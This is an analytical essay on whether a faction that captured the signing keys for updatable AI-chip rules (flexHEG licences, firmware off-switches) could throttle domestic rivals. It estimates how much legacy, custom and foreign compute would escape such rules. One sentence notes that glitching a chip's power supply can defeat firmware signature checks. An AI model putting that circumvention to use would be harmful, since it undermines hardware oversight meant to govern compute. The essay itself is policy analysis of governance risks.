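# Would control over the rules on AI chips give a political faction a decisive advantage at home?

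## What are updatable rules on AI chips, and what could a faction do with them?

AI chips are processors specialised for the arithmetic behind artificial intelligence. Nvidia, the leading maker, sells graphics processors (GPUs), and Google designs its own chips, called TPUs. Cloud companies and AI developers install thousands of these chips in data centres to supply computing power, or "compute". A common unit of compute is the H100-equivalent, the peak speed of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip launched in 2022.

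Compute has two main uses, training and inference. Training starts with a model whose internal numbers, called weights, are random. The developer runs a large body of data through the model and adjusts the weights until the model does its task well. In inference, the finished model takes a user's input and produces an output. A large training run uses thousands of connected chips for weeks or months, while running a single copy of a finished model takes far fewer.

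Whoever owns an AI chip currently decides what it computes. Some researchers and legislators want to build chips with limits that an outside authority could change after the sale through signed updates. Such a limit might cap the size of a training run, or make the chip stop when its licence runs out. Proponents are mostly concerned with smuggling, terrorism and arms control between states.

If a faction inside one country captured the authority that signs the updates, it could slow or stop its domestic rivals' chips and leave its own running. The faction might be a leader's inner circle, an agency or the leadership of a chip company, and its rivals might be AI companies, opposition parties, courts, state governments, news organisations or parts of the security services. No country enforces updatable rules on AI chips at scale, so there is no such authority to capture yet.

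A decisive domestic advantage is a lead large and lasting enough for the faction to take or keep power against the resistance of all its domestic rivals. A faction that shut down one AI company for a month would do real damage but fall far short of this. How long the lead lasts matters as much as its size, because rivals would turn to chips sold before the rules, computers abroad and more efficient algorithms. A lead that lasts only until they have done so may be too short to use.

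### How a chip would enforce the rules

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is the design with the most detailed public description. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) worked it out for ARIA, a British government research agency, in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. They intended it to let two states that distrust each other prove that they were keeping to an agreement on AI without opening their models to each other.

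The first component is a guarantee processor, a small general-purpose processor that sits between the AI chip and the outside world. It can access all the data and instructions that go in or out, so it can check what the chip is doing and block work that breaks a rule in its firmware (the low-level code that runs the device). To measure the compute behind a model, each guarantee processor attaches a signed "receipt" to every intermediate result, recording how many operations went into it. The counts add up from one result to the next, so the developer can prove that the finished model took fewer than a given number of operations without revealing the exact figure.

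A sealed enclosure surrounds the guarantee processor, the AI chip and its memory. If anyone tries to open it, a detector wipes the secret keys inside, and the designers could also have it blow microscopic fuses that ruin the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues keep this trigger separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can set it off remotely. A faction therefore could not use the fuses as a kill switch, and its power would have to come through the updates.

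The guarantee processor accepts new firmware, and new rules with it, only if the required parties have cryptographically signed it. Those parties could be anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, add that an update could change the conditions for accepting later updates. This may be the most important part of the design for the capture scenario, because a faction that once gathered enough signatures could remove the requirement for the other parties to sign later updates.

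Updates also expire, and a clock on the device keeps the time. In an example from Petrie and colleagues, a chip blocks itself if its owner has not installed a new update within three months. The companion paper on governance, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), suggests perhaps one month for the earliest versions, so that the makers can patch bugs quickly.

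A chip's owner controls what information reaches it and could filter out an order to shut down, but cannot forge a licence renewal. Petrie and colleagues conclude that a licence that expires is the only reliable form of remote off-switch. The holder of the signing key would therefore shut chips down by withholding the signature needed to renew their licences.

The renewal interval therefore determines how quickly any abuse could take effect. If a rival's chips ran on three-month licences, with expiry dates spread evenly over the quarter, and a faction stopped renewing them, a third of the chips would stop within a month, half within about six weeks, and all within three months. With one-month licences, they would all stop within a month. The longer interval gives the rival time to go to court, warn the public or move its work elsewhere. But Petrie and colleagues make the interval programmable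 so that the authority can shorten it when a situation seems to call for it, and a faction would have every reason to do so. An owner who saw a hostile update coming could delay installing it only until the current one expired. Once the new update was installed, rollback protection would stop the device from loading older firmware.

### Three kinds of power over a chip

How much a faction would gain depends on which powers the chips confer, and the flexHEG papers distinguish three.

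Under verification only, the owner uses the chip to prove facts such as its rough location or the size of a training run, and the chip never blocks any work. Petrie and colleagues argue that this gives a state no coercive power it did not already have. The owner knows what each proof contains and can decline to give it. The state may respond with fines or a raid, but it already has those powers, and a faction that could use them against its rivals would have little need for the chips. Verification would still give the faction information, and perhaps a pretext for using those powers.

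A ruleset is a set of limits that every chip enforces in the same way. For example, chips might stop any training run above a certain size unless the model had passed particular safety tests. Petrie and colleagues expect that the people who write the rules could not easily exert arbitrary power over any one user, because the same code applies to everyone.

Discretionary enforcement lets an authority decide what particular devices may do. Its main form is the operating licence, a signed permission that expires and without which a chip will not do certain things, or will not run at all. The authority can directly throttle a chosen rival by letting its licences lapse while renewing another company's. Location rules can have the same effect. A chip might have to exchange signals with a trusted server nearby before it starts, and if those signals identify the chip, whoever runs the server can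 disable it by not answering. Petrie and colleagues suggest making the signals anonymous, but note that the authority could refuse to answer anonymous signals.

Even licences usually can't single out a newspaper or a political party, because a flexHEG device cannot detect who ultimately benefits from a computation. The device's owner is often a large cloud company, and a newspaper or party typically rents a little time on it or uses a model that somebody else runs. If the faction let the licences lapse, it would cut off the cloud company and all its customers. To cut off only the newspaper, it would have to pressure the cloud company by other means or require a verified identity for each user. Petrie and colleagues mention verified connections between individual people and models, but as a way to stop developers from splitting one large system into pieces that each look harmless. The rivals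 most exposed to licences are therefore those with large fleets of their own chips, in practice AI developers and cloud companies.

Rules that apply equally to everyone can still give the people who write them discretionary power. Aarne and Petrie concede that no clear mechanism would keep rules neutral. A majority of signatories could pass a rule that slows one type of chip or model, knowing that one state is its main user. The same argument applies within a country, where a governing faction could write a rule to target the chips that one company happens to own.

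Exemptions offer a simpler route. Take a rule under which no cluster may link more than 1,000 chips, except for workloads that carry a signed approval. Every chip in the country runs identical code. A rival with 100,000 chips now owns a hundred separate islands. A training run that would have occupied the whole fleet for 90 days needs 9 million chip-days, and on one island that takes 9,000 days, or nearly 25 years, unless the rival finds a way to train across islands. Inference would suffer much less, since a copy of a finished model fits inside the cap. The faction, meanwhile, signs approvals for its own training runs. (The numbers are invented, and the comparison ignores losses from coordinating very large clusters.)

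Some proposals already include rules of this kind, for reasons unrelated to politics. Aarne and Petrie describe a scheme for use after a serious AI accident, in which chips would at first block all work above a moderate size and the authorities would then add exceptions for particular types of work. The rules would then amount to a list of what is allowed above that size. Whoever signs the exceptions holds much the same power as whoever signs the licences, so one can learn little from a mechanism's label without knowing what exceptions it permits and who grants them.

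### Safeguards against abuse

In their work on flexHEG, Petrie and colleagues write that a global regime to control compute would have "significant potential for abuse", and that whoever sets the rules could "very cheaply exert great power over the uses of the devices". Aarne and Petrie write that licences issued by the government of the country where a chip operates would also give that government substantially more power over individual users. The main defence in flexHEG is to spread the signing power. In the basic version, all of a small set of approvers must sign each new ruleset, so any of them can veto it.

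Those approvers are major states or blocs, and the proposal addresses abuse of the system by one state against another rather than by a faction at home. If China and the European Union held vetoes over the rules on American chips, a faction in Washington could not rewrite those rules alone, which would incidentally protect its domestic rivals. A purely national scheme would need domestic approvers, perhaps a regulator, a court and a committee of the legislature. These would protect the rivals only while they stayed independent of the faction, and a faction strong enough to capture the licensing office may be close to capturing them too. But capturing them would take time and be hard to hide.

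Requiring more signatures makes it harder for a faction to impose a new rule, but easier for it to block a licence. If a regulator, a court and a legislative committee must all sign before a chip may run, any one of them can shut down a rival by refusing. If any one signature is enough, a faction must control all three to do this. In their discussion of abuse, Aarne and Petrie recommend requiring only one signature, with states as the signatories. Petrie and colleagues' catalogue of mechanisms also lists licences that need the signatures of all or most governments, as a means to international accountability. Such licences would make it harder for a company to keep its machines on.

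The same trade-off affects expiry. If every approver must sign each update, a disagreement can lock all chips, and any one approver can demand concessions by threatening not to sign. Aarne and Petrie are most concerned about a party that has secretly broken the rules on its own chips, because it could add to its advantage by refusing to sign updates for everyone else's. They propose letting some fraction of the approvers, perhaps only one, extend the current rules unchanged. An independent court with that power could keep a rival's chips running under the old rules while it heard the case.

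Another safeguard is a baseline ruleset, a set of computations that a chip always allows, even after its other permissions expire. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. It could permit any work on clusters small enough to pose little danger, and it could permanently permit certain approved models. A throttled newspaper or party could then still run a capable model on modest equipment. A throttled AI company could keep serving approved models to its customers, but it could not train a competitive successor. Aarne and Petrie expect that major states would find a permanent exclusion from frontier research unacceptable, and a rival AI company would object just as strongly. A baseline is also hard to build, because nobody could force owners to update it and any loophole would stay open. Aarne and Petrie doubt that early versions of the technology could include one.

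David Dalrymple, who devised the original flexHEG concept, wanted stronger protection. His ruleset would restrict its own future changes so that no later update could add surveillance or a back door, and no authority would need to know who owned which chip. Petrie and colleagues, Dalrymple among them, judge this infeasible for now. Nobody knows how to define a "back door" precisely enough for firmware to detect one. Early enclosures will also not be perfectly secure, so inspectors would have to check them, which requires a registry of owners and locations. A faction would need the same kind of registry to identify its rivals' chips.

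The last argument in flexHEG's defence is that governments would adopt such a regime only if they believed AI to be about as dangerous as nuclear technology, and that governments with this belief would impose some form of control even without flexHEG, probably a more intrusive one. This is a fair point about whether flexHEG makes things worse overall, but it does not help much with the domestic question, because a faction could act against a rival faster by withholding a signature than through a cruder regime of reports and inspections.

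### Objections from industry, and what exists in December 2026

Industry objects to off-switches mainly on security grounds. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published a blog post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, in which he argued that a kill switch in a chip is a permanent flaw that would help hackers and hostile states. He cited as a precedent the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with built-in access for the American government. Reber worries that someone could steal control of the switch, whereas in the faction scenario its lawful holder misuses it. The chip would respond the same way in both cases, because it checks only whether a signature is valid, and a thief's copy of the signing key produces the same signature as an official's. The flexHEG papers answer the security objection with open designs that outsiders can audit. Audits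 can find hidden flaws, but they can't stop someone who holds the key from using it for a bad purpose.

The industry also objects that the technology may not work, though so far that dispute has been about tracking chips, a milder measure than disabling them. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reports that the Chip Security Act, which eight members of the US House of Representatives from both parties introduced in May 2025, would require makers to build in a way to verify their chips' location before exporting them. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. One of the bill's sponsors, the Illinois Democrat Bill Foster, has since said that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could of course do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately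 Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) cites his interview with MIT Technology Review. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. The CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, says working prototypes of location checks already run on H100 chips.

Of the three powers, the Chip Security Act concerns verification. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, it would accept inspections, company declarations or signals from the chip as proof of location, and would require makers to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users. It would not let anyone disable a diverted chip. The Act targets exports rather than a domestic rival's data centre, although a maker might well find it simpler to put the same location feature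 in every chip.

At the start of December 2026, it was still unclear whether the Chip Security Act would become law. Supporters hoped to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. The full House had approved its version of that bill by mid-October, while the Senate Armed Services Committee had written the Senate's version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The Senate version already contained the Chip Security Act, The Korea Times reported on 11 November (*US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). Lawmakers spent November circulating revised wording, and the House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the final text (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

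Off-switches have also come up in Congress. Before the Chip Security Act existed, Foster told Reuters that he wanted regulators to write rules to stop chips from booting without a proper licence under export controls. The Act does not include this, but Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that in 2027 he will propose a law requiring advanced processors to have a licence to operate, which each chip would check before connecting. This would be discretionary enforcement in the flexHEG sense. For a domestic faction, the most important detail is whether the law would apply to chips inside the United States, but Foster has not yet published a text.

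Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool, introduced in 2025, identifies and locates chips and lets data-centre operators monitor them. Nvidia says it covers more than 100,000 GPUs. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use the tool so that the US Commerce Department could audit them, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The announcement does not mention any power to stop the chips.

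A crude off-switch might not need new hardware. Petrie and Aarne think that modified firmware could make existing chips require periodic authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator. Many devices already accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, so a government would need the manufacturer's cooperation to do this, and a faction inside the manufacturer would already have the signing keys. This protection is weak against an owner with physical access, because a well-timed disturbance to the chip's power supply can make the signature check pass when it should fail. An AI company facing ruin would have reason to try this.

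Rules built into the hardware would resist such tricks better but arrive much later. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take one to four years to add the components to all the leading chip designs, and a further 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones in frontier work. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts in earnest, or longer if the growth in new chips slows. A manufacturer that began in January 2027 would finish the changeover between 2030 and 2034. Until then, there would still be many chips in the country that a faction holding the keys could not switch off.

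## How much computing power at home would the rules not reach?

The number of those chips depends on how many are in use when the rules begin and how fast new ones outnumber them. The best public figures are in *AI Chip Sales*, a database compiled by the research institute Epoch AI from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents (H100e) worldwide by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Buyers need weeks or months to install new chips, so perhaps 12 to 16 million H100e were running at that point.

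The quarterly sales in Epoch AI's *AI chip production* add up to about 1.6 million H100e by the end of 2023 and 6.9 million by the end of 2024. Customers bought about 13 million more in 2025, nearly tripling the total. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that quarterly sales had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If sales grew 2.5-fold again in 2026, customers would buy about 33 million H100e that year, bringing the total to roughly 53 million.

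Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, which draws on customs records. At that share, the United States had about 14 million H100e at the end of 2025 and would have about 38 million a year later.

These numbers are rough. Most of Epoch AI's sales estimates have ranges that span a factor of about two. Epoch AI counts only dedicated AI chips from five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), so its estimates leave out the graphics cards in home computers. The American figure also leaves out computing power that rivals could rent in other countries.

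### How fast legacy chips would shrink as a share

Legacy chips are the AI chips sold before the rules applied to new ones. Suppose that from some date every new chip enforces the rules, and total compute grows by a factor of g each year. The amount of legacy compute stays the same, so after n years it makes up 1/g^n of the total. If g is 2.5, that share is 40% after one year and 16% after two.

A growth factor of 2.5 matches the recent trend in sales. A more cautious figure is 1.7, based on Epoch AI's finding that the hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) have been increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year. If a dollar kept buying the same amount of compute, the stock would eventually grow at that rate too. But chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so growth of 1.7 would already mean a marked slowdown.

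Spending may not keep growing either. Epoch AI expects total AI investment to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026 and sees no guarantee of rapid growth afterwards. In a pessimistic case, the stock grows 2.5-fold in the year before the rules begin, and yearly sales then stay flat. Sales in that last year make up 60% of the stock at the start of the rules, so each later year adds another 60% of that original amount, and after n years legacy chips make up 1/(1 + 0.6n) of the total.

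Old chips also leave service. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) puts the typical lifespan of an Nvidia AI chip at three to six years. Its totals leave out retirements because new sales are far larger, but retirements matter more after a mandate, when nobody can replace a legacy chip with another one. If every chip serves for exactly L years, the legacy share after n years is (1/g^n − 1/g^L) / (1 − 1/g^L), which reaches zero when n equals L. The table gives the results.

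| Growth of the stock | Retirement of chips | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year | none | 40% | 16% | 6.4% |
| 2.5-fold a year | after 6 years | 40% | 16% | 6.0% |
| 2.5-fold a year | after 3 years | 36% | 10% | 0% |
| 1.7-fold a year | none | 59% | 35% | 20% |
| 1.7-fold a year | after 6 years | 57% | 32% | 17% |
| 1.7-fold a year | after 3 years | 48% | 18% | 0% |
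| Flat yearly sales | none | 63% | 45% | 36% |

A three-year life is probably too short for this purpose. Companies retire working chips mostly because newer ones would make better use of the same electricity and floor space. The energy efficiency of leading chips improves by about 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, so a three-year-old design uses nearly three times as much electricity for the same work. A rival whose new chips might stop at any moment would have little to put in the freed space, so it would keep the old ones running until they failed. If 5% failed each year (a rate chosen only for illustration), 86% would be left after three years, and the 6.4% in the first row would fall to about 5.5%.

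The calculation also assumes an overnight change, but makers sell old and new designs side by side for a while. Nvidia's move from its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, to its Blackwell generation gives an idea of the delay. Blackwell chips made up about 41% of the compute that Nvidia sold in the last quarter of 2024, when they first appear in Epoch AI's table, and about 95% three quarters later. Their share over those four quarters was 79%. If a governed generation replaced an ungoverned one at that pace, with the stock growing 2.5-fold a year, ungoverned chips would make up about 52% of compute after one year, 21% after two and 8% after three. The overlap would delay the faction by only about four months.

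The date when governed chips start to ship affects the amount of legacy compute far more than its share of the total. Suppose chipmakers began the redesign in January 2027. If it took one year, the low end of Petrie and Aarne's estimate, and the stock grew 2.5-fold a year, buyers would hold about 130 million H100e of legacy chips when governed chips started to ship. If it took four years, the high end, and the stock grew 1.7-fold a year, they would hold about 440 million. In both cases the legacy share would then fall along the same curves as before.

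### Chips that Google and Amazon make for themselves

The discussion so far assumes that the rules cover every new chip. A law that covered only the chips Nvidia and AMD sell to other companies would miss those that cloud companies design for their own data centres, chiefly Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. In the first three quarters of 2025, TPUs made up about 19% of the compute in Epoch AI's sales table and Trainium about 10%. TPU shipments grew to the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100 chips in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI.

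If 29% of new compute stayed exempt and total compute grew by a factor of g each year, the ungoverned share after n years would be 0.29 + 0.71/g^n. With 2.5-fold growth, that share would still be about 57% after one year, 40% after two and 34% after three, and it would never fall below 29%. This exemption would therefore help rivals more than all the legacy chips together, provided that Google or Amazon let them use the exempt chips. The AI developer Anthropic would probably benefit most, because Amazon has built two data centres for it that hold about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips (an estimate by You and colleagues).

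A legislature that wanted the rules to work would have little reason to grant such an exemption, and it could reach custom chips through their suppliers. Google designs the overall architecture of a TPU, but it buys the finished chips from Broadcom, which does the physical design and orders them from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures nearly all AI chips. Amazon also works with outside design firms. A governed design could even spread faster among TPUs than among Nvidia's chips because, according to You and colleagues, production switches from one TPU to its successor with little overlap.

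The harder problem is that Google both makes and owns its TPUs. If the rules were enforced only by firmware that the maker signs, Google would hold the signing keys for rules meant to restrain it. It also knows the design in detail and has physical access to every chip in its own buildings. Rules on TPUs would need signatures from outside the company and an enclosure that outsiders could inspect, which is roughly the full flexHEG design. A cheaper firmware scheme would give a faction power over Google's chips only if Google cooperated.

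### What the legacy chips could still do

A small share of a large stock can still be a lot of computing power. AI researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual additions and multiplications. According to Epoch AI, the largest training run with a published estimate as of 2025 produced Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Companies may well have trained larger models since without disclosing the figures.

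An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at the precision developers have traditionally used for training, which is half its speed in the 8-bit arithmetic used to define the H100e unit. Training runs get only part of a chip's peak speed because chips wait for data and for one another. At 35% of the 10^15 peak, one chip performs about 2.7 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, so the run would need about 184,000 chips. That is 0.9% of the compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025 and about 1.3% of the American share.

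In principle, then, the legacy chips of 2025 could have supported about a hundred training runs of this size at once. They would also remain good enough for such runs for some years. Epoch AI puts the median time between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it at 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years across designs. In December 2025, three years after the H100 began shipping, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still mainly used Hopper chips, according to an analysis of export policy by IFP, a Washington think tank. Most legacy chips would be recent when the rules began, because sales grow so quickly. About two-thirds of the compute sold by the end of 2025 was sold that year.

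This is reassuring about a rival's ability to repeat Grok 4, but less so about its ability to keep up with later models. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend continued, a leading run would need about 5% of the end-2025 stock after one year, 23% after two and 115% after three. The trend probably can't last that long, because it would soon require more chips than the industry makes. Even so, a rival limited to a fixed stock of old chips could train models as large as those of 2025 for years while the largest new models became too large for it to train.

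As with a baseline ruleset, this hurts some rivals much more than others. A tiny part of the legacy stock would be plenty for a newspaper, a court or an opposition party, but an AI company that sells access to the best models has to keep pace with its competitors.

### Who holds the legacy chips

Five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. A legacy chip in a Microsoft data centre has no rules built in, but a rival can use it only if Microsoft agrees to rent it out. With or without chip rules, the government could pressure these companies into refusing to rent to rivals.

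Many of the rivals most exposed to throttling also rent chips, as the table shows. The estimates come from Epoch AI, and the ownership details come from its *AI Chip Owners*. The rows overlap because Google's total includes chips it rents to Anthropic and others. The totals for Google and Meta also include some chips that were not yet running.

| Company | AI compute at the end of 2025 (million H100e) | Who owns most of the chips |
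|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 | Google |
| Meta | about 2.3 | Meta |
| OpenAI | about 1.7 | Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Anthropic | probably over 1 | Amazon and Google |
| xAI | 0.6 to 0.7 | xAI, now part of SpaceX |

Among the major companies that only develop AI, xAI alone owned most of the chips it used. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on contracts with cloud companies, and a contract protects its holder only as long as the courts enforce it and the cloud company wants to honour it.

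Owners outside the big five held the other 29% of world compute, or about 5.8 million H100e. Almost all of the roughly 10% of world compute that has ended up in China is part of this. Excluding it leaves about 19%, or just under 4 million H100e, some of which is in other countries. That is still enough for about twenty training runs the size of Grok 4's. But it includes the data centres of xAI and of cloud companies such as CoreWeave, so a few large firms also control much of it. If world compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year, these chips would make up about 1.2% of it three years after the rules began.

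The independent owners also already have customers. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in 2026 because supply was tight. A rival whose own chips had stopped would have to outbid those customers, perhaps while every other throttled company was trying to do the same. A high enough price can persuade an owner to rent even to a direct competitor. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. A faction would try to make such deals illegal or dangerous for the owner.

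A developer could therefore fall behind much faster than the national average implies. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Suppose a faction froze one developer's fleet at its present size while a competitor of the same size kept growing at that pace. The frozen developer would have a quarter of its competitor's compute after one year, 6% after two and less than 2% after three. These figures use the same formula as before, with g equal to 4, and assume that the frozen developer can keep all the chips it rents.

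### Inference on older chips

H100e figures overstate how useful legacy chips are for running finished models. When a model writes a response one word at a time, the chip spends much of its time moving the model's weights from memory to its processors, so its speed is often limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which memory can deliver data. The total memory bandwidth of AI chips has grown about 4.1-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, faster than their peak speed. Newer systems also connect more chips closely enough to work together on one response.

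In November 2026 Epoch AI combined these factors into an index of inference performance. By this measure, the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through a long task in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while ordinary compute grew 2.6-fold. If both rates continued, legacy chips would provide about 38% of ordinary compute but only 22% of agentic inference after one year, and about 6% and 1% after three. One year of data is weak evidence of a trend, and some of the gain probably came from a change of chip generation that will not happen every year. For a contest over power at home, the direction matters more than the exact rates, because much of what a faction might want from AI, such as surveillance or persuasion at scale, is inference.

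Older chips would still serve modest needs well. They can run most models that new chips can, but they are slower and use more electricity per response. Those drawbacks would hurt a company that serves millions of customers much more than a party's research office.

### Stockpiling before a mandate

Anyone who expected the rules, including rivals, could buy chips before they took effect, since a law would follow months of public debate and redesigning the chips would take at least a year. Much of the stockpile would exist even if nobody planned it. On Epoch AI's assumptions about installation times, between 4 and 8 million H100e had been sold but were not yet running at the end of 2025. If a law applied to chips by date of sale, all of these would count as legacy chips.

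A large company could afford to build a stockpile deliberately. Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, counts as about 2.5 H100e, and Epoch AI estimates its price at $43,000. The 184,000 H100e in the example above would take about 73,000 B300s, which would cost $3.1 billion before servers, networks and buildings. By comparison, OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Each B300 draws 1,400 watts, and a data centre uses about twice as much power as the chips inside it, so the site would need roughly 200 megawatts. A company can't hide a site like that, and a newspaper or a state government could hardly afford one.

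Supply would limit stockpiling more than money would. AI developers already want more chips than they can get, and AI chips took over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Makers therefore could not quickly produce a few million extra ungoverned chips. Most of the chips one buyer stockpiled would otherwise have gone to other buyers. Total legacy compute would grow little, but more of it would end up with rich companies worried about the rules, which might include the faction's allies.

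Chips in storage also lose value quickly. A chip bought a year after its release and stored for two more years would, at the median, have about one year of frontier training left. A rival would do better to install and use its chips immediately, so sensible stockpiling would be much like buying early. The lawmakers could remove even the advantage of buying early by applying the rules to every chip in the country, regardless of when it was sold.

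### Bringing old chips under the rules

Applying the rules to every chip would require a way to govern those already in use. flexHEG proposes a census of existing chips, followed by a retrofit. A census could make quick progress because ownership is concentrated. Five companies could account for 71% of the world's AI compute from their own records, and the makers know to whom they shipped the rest, although chips that pass through resellers are harder to trace. So far, Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool covers only about 1% of the Nvidia AI chips sold by the end of 2025.

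Physically retrofitting servers would mean putting them into sealed enclosures with a guarantee processor, which would be slow but not impossible. Chipmakers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, according to Epoch AI, which would fill 2.5 million servers at eight chips each. If a technician could refit ten servers a day, which may be generous, a thousand technicians would need about a year. Meanwhile, the number of chips keeps growing, and so does the cost of shutting down machines that customers are paying for.

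A firmware update that adds licences to existing chips, as Petrie and Aarne suggest, would be much quicker. If all five hyperscalers installed it on the first day, only 29% of compute would still be ungoverned. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year, that share would fall to about 12% after one year and 5% after two. Without the update, reaching 5% would take more than three years. The update would therefore bring the decline forward by about 16 months, which is the main reason to doubt the reassuring figures in the earlier table.

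But a legacy chip has no licence to expire, so its owner can leave the old firmware in place and lose nothing at first. Over time, the manufacturer could put pressure on owners who had not updated by refusing them repairs, security fixes and new versions of its software. The law could add fines or seizure. Hyperscalers have government contracts and shareholders to protect, so they would probably install an update that the law required. A rival that owned its data centre and feared for its survival might refuse, and the faction would then have to send inspectors or police to the building.

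## Could rivals rent computing power abroad or pool scattered chips?

A rival that feared inspections could move its work to a country where the inspectors have no authority. Going by the customs-based estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 18% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to countries other than the United States and China. If the world's stock reaches roughly 53 million H100e at the end of 2026, 18% of it would be about 9.5 million, more than five times what OpenAI was using a year earlier.

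The foreign share of new compute is shrinking. The United States received 60% to 63% of new compute each year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that draws on Epoch AI's data. In a separate Epoch AI count of GPU clusters, the United States had about three-quarters of total performance in May 2025 and China had 15%, which would leave about 10% elsewhere.

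### How much of the foreign compute a rival could rent

A chip's location is a poor guide to who controls it. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle held 66% of the world cloud market in mid-2025, and the American share of AI compute was probably higher, according to *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025). Microsoft runs data centres in Ireland, but its headquarters, executives and largest government contracts are in the United States. A faction that could frighten Microsoft into refusing a customer in Virginia could also make it refuse that customer in Dublin.

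Officials may be able to stop a chip lease without a formal rule. Oracle had reportedly agreed to lease 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent for five years, but cancelled in early November 2026 after American officials expressed concern, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. The rule that would have restricted such a lease came out only later that month. Refusing an American customer would cause a bigger scandal at home, but Oracle would face the same kind of pressure from officials.

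Chinese companies already rent much of the rest. ChinaTalk estimates that they rent the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100 chips in clusters large enough for frontier work, and most of the overseas sites that can be linked to Chinese companies are in the Malaysian state of Johor. Epoch AI notes that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, so the remaining foreign chips have customers too.

The table subtracts these groups in turn. The fractions in the third and fifth rows are guesses.

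| | Million H100e | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| World stock at the end of 2026 | 53 | Projection from sales |
| Outside the United States and China | 9.5 | 18% of the stock |
| Outside American companies' data centres | 3.2 | Assumes one-third |
| Not rented to Chinese companies | 2.0 | Subtracts 1.2 million |
| Free for a new tenant within weeks | 0.2 | Assumes one-tenth |

The last figure is about enough for one training run the size of Grok 4's, and about 12% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. If American companies owned only half of the chips abroad and a quarter of the rest were available, the figure would be about 0.9 million. That would be enough to run a large AI company at roughly half its 2025 size.

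Finding chips to rent would be harder than paying for them. Anthropic's deal with xAI implies a price of at most $50,000 per H100e per year. At that price, renting the chips for a run the size of Grok 4's would cost about $2.3 billion. A leading AI company could raise this, although foreign owners would charge more to a desperate customer with a powerful enemy.

A large block of computing power in Johor may soon come free. If the United States enforces its new restrictions on Chinese tenants, the owners of the sites there will need other customers, and an American AI company would be an obvious choice. But the owners also need American permission to import their next generation of chips. The same is true in the Gulf. The United Arab Emirates' May 2025 agreement with the Trump administration included plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, according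 to Egan. A government with that much at stake would hesitate to host a company that Washington wanted to weaken.

### Whether foreign chips would carry the same rules

Nearly all the AI chips in these countries come from American designers. Huawei, the main alternative, will make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, Epoch AI estimates, and perhaps about 1% as much in 2028. If the rules covered every chip that Nvidia and its American competitors sold, a chip in Frankfurt would need the same signed licence as a chip in Texas. Moving abroad would then give the rival only a few more legacy chips, and the share of legacy chips would shrink there as it does at home.

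A mandate that covered only chips installed in the United States would leave the foreign stock ungoverned, and that stock would grow every year. This would be the best case for a throttled rival, but Congress has so far focused on exports. Under the Chip Security Act, chips abroad may carry location checks before those in the United States do, and off-switches could be introduced in the same order.

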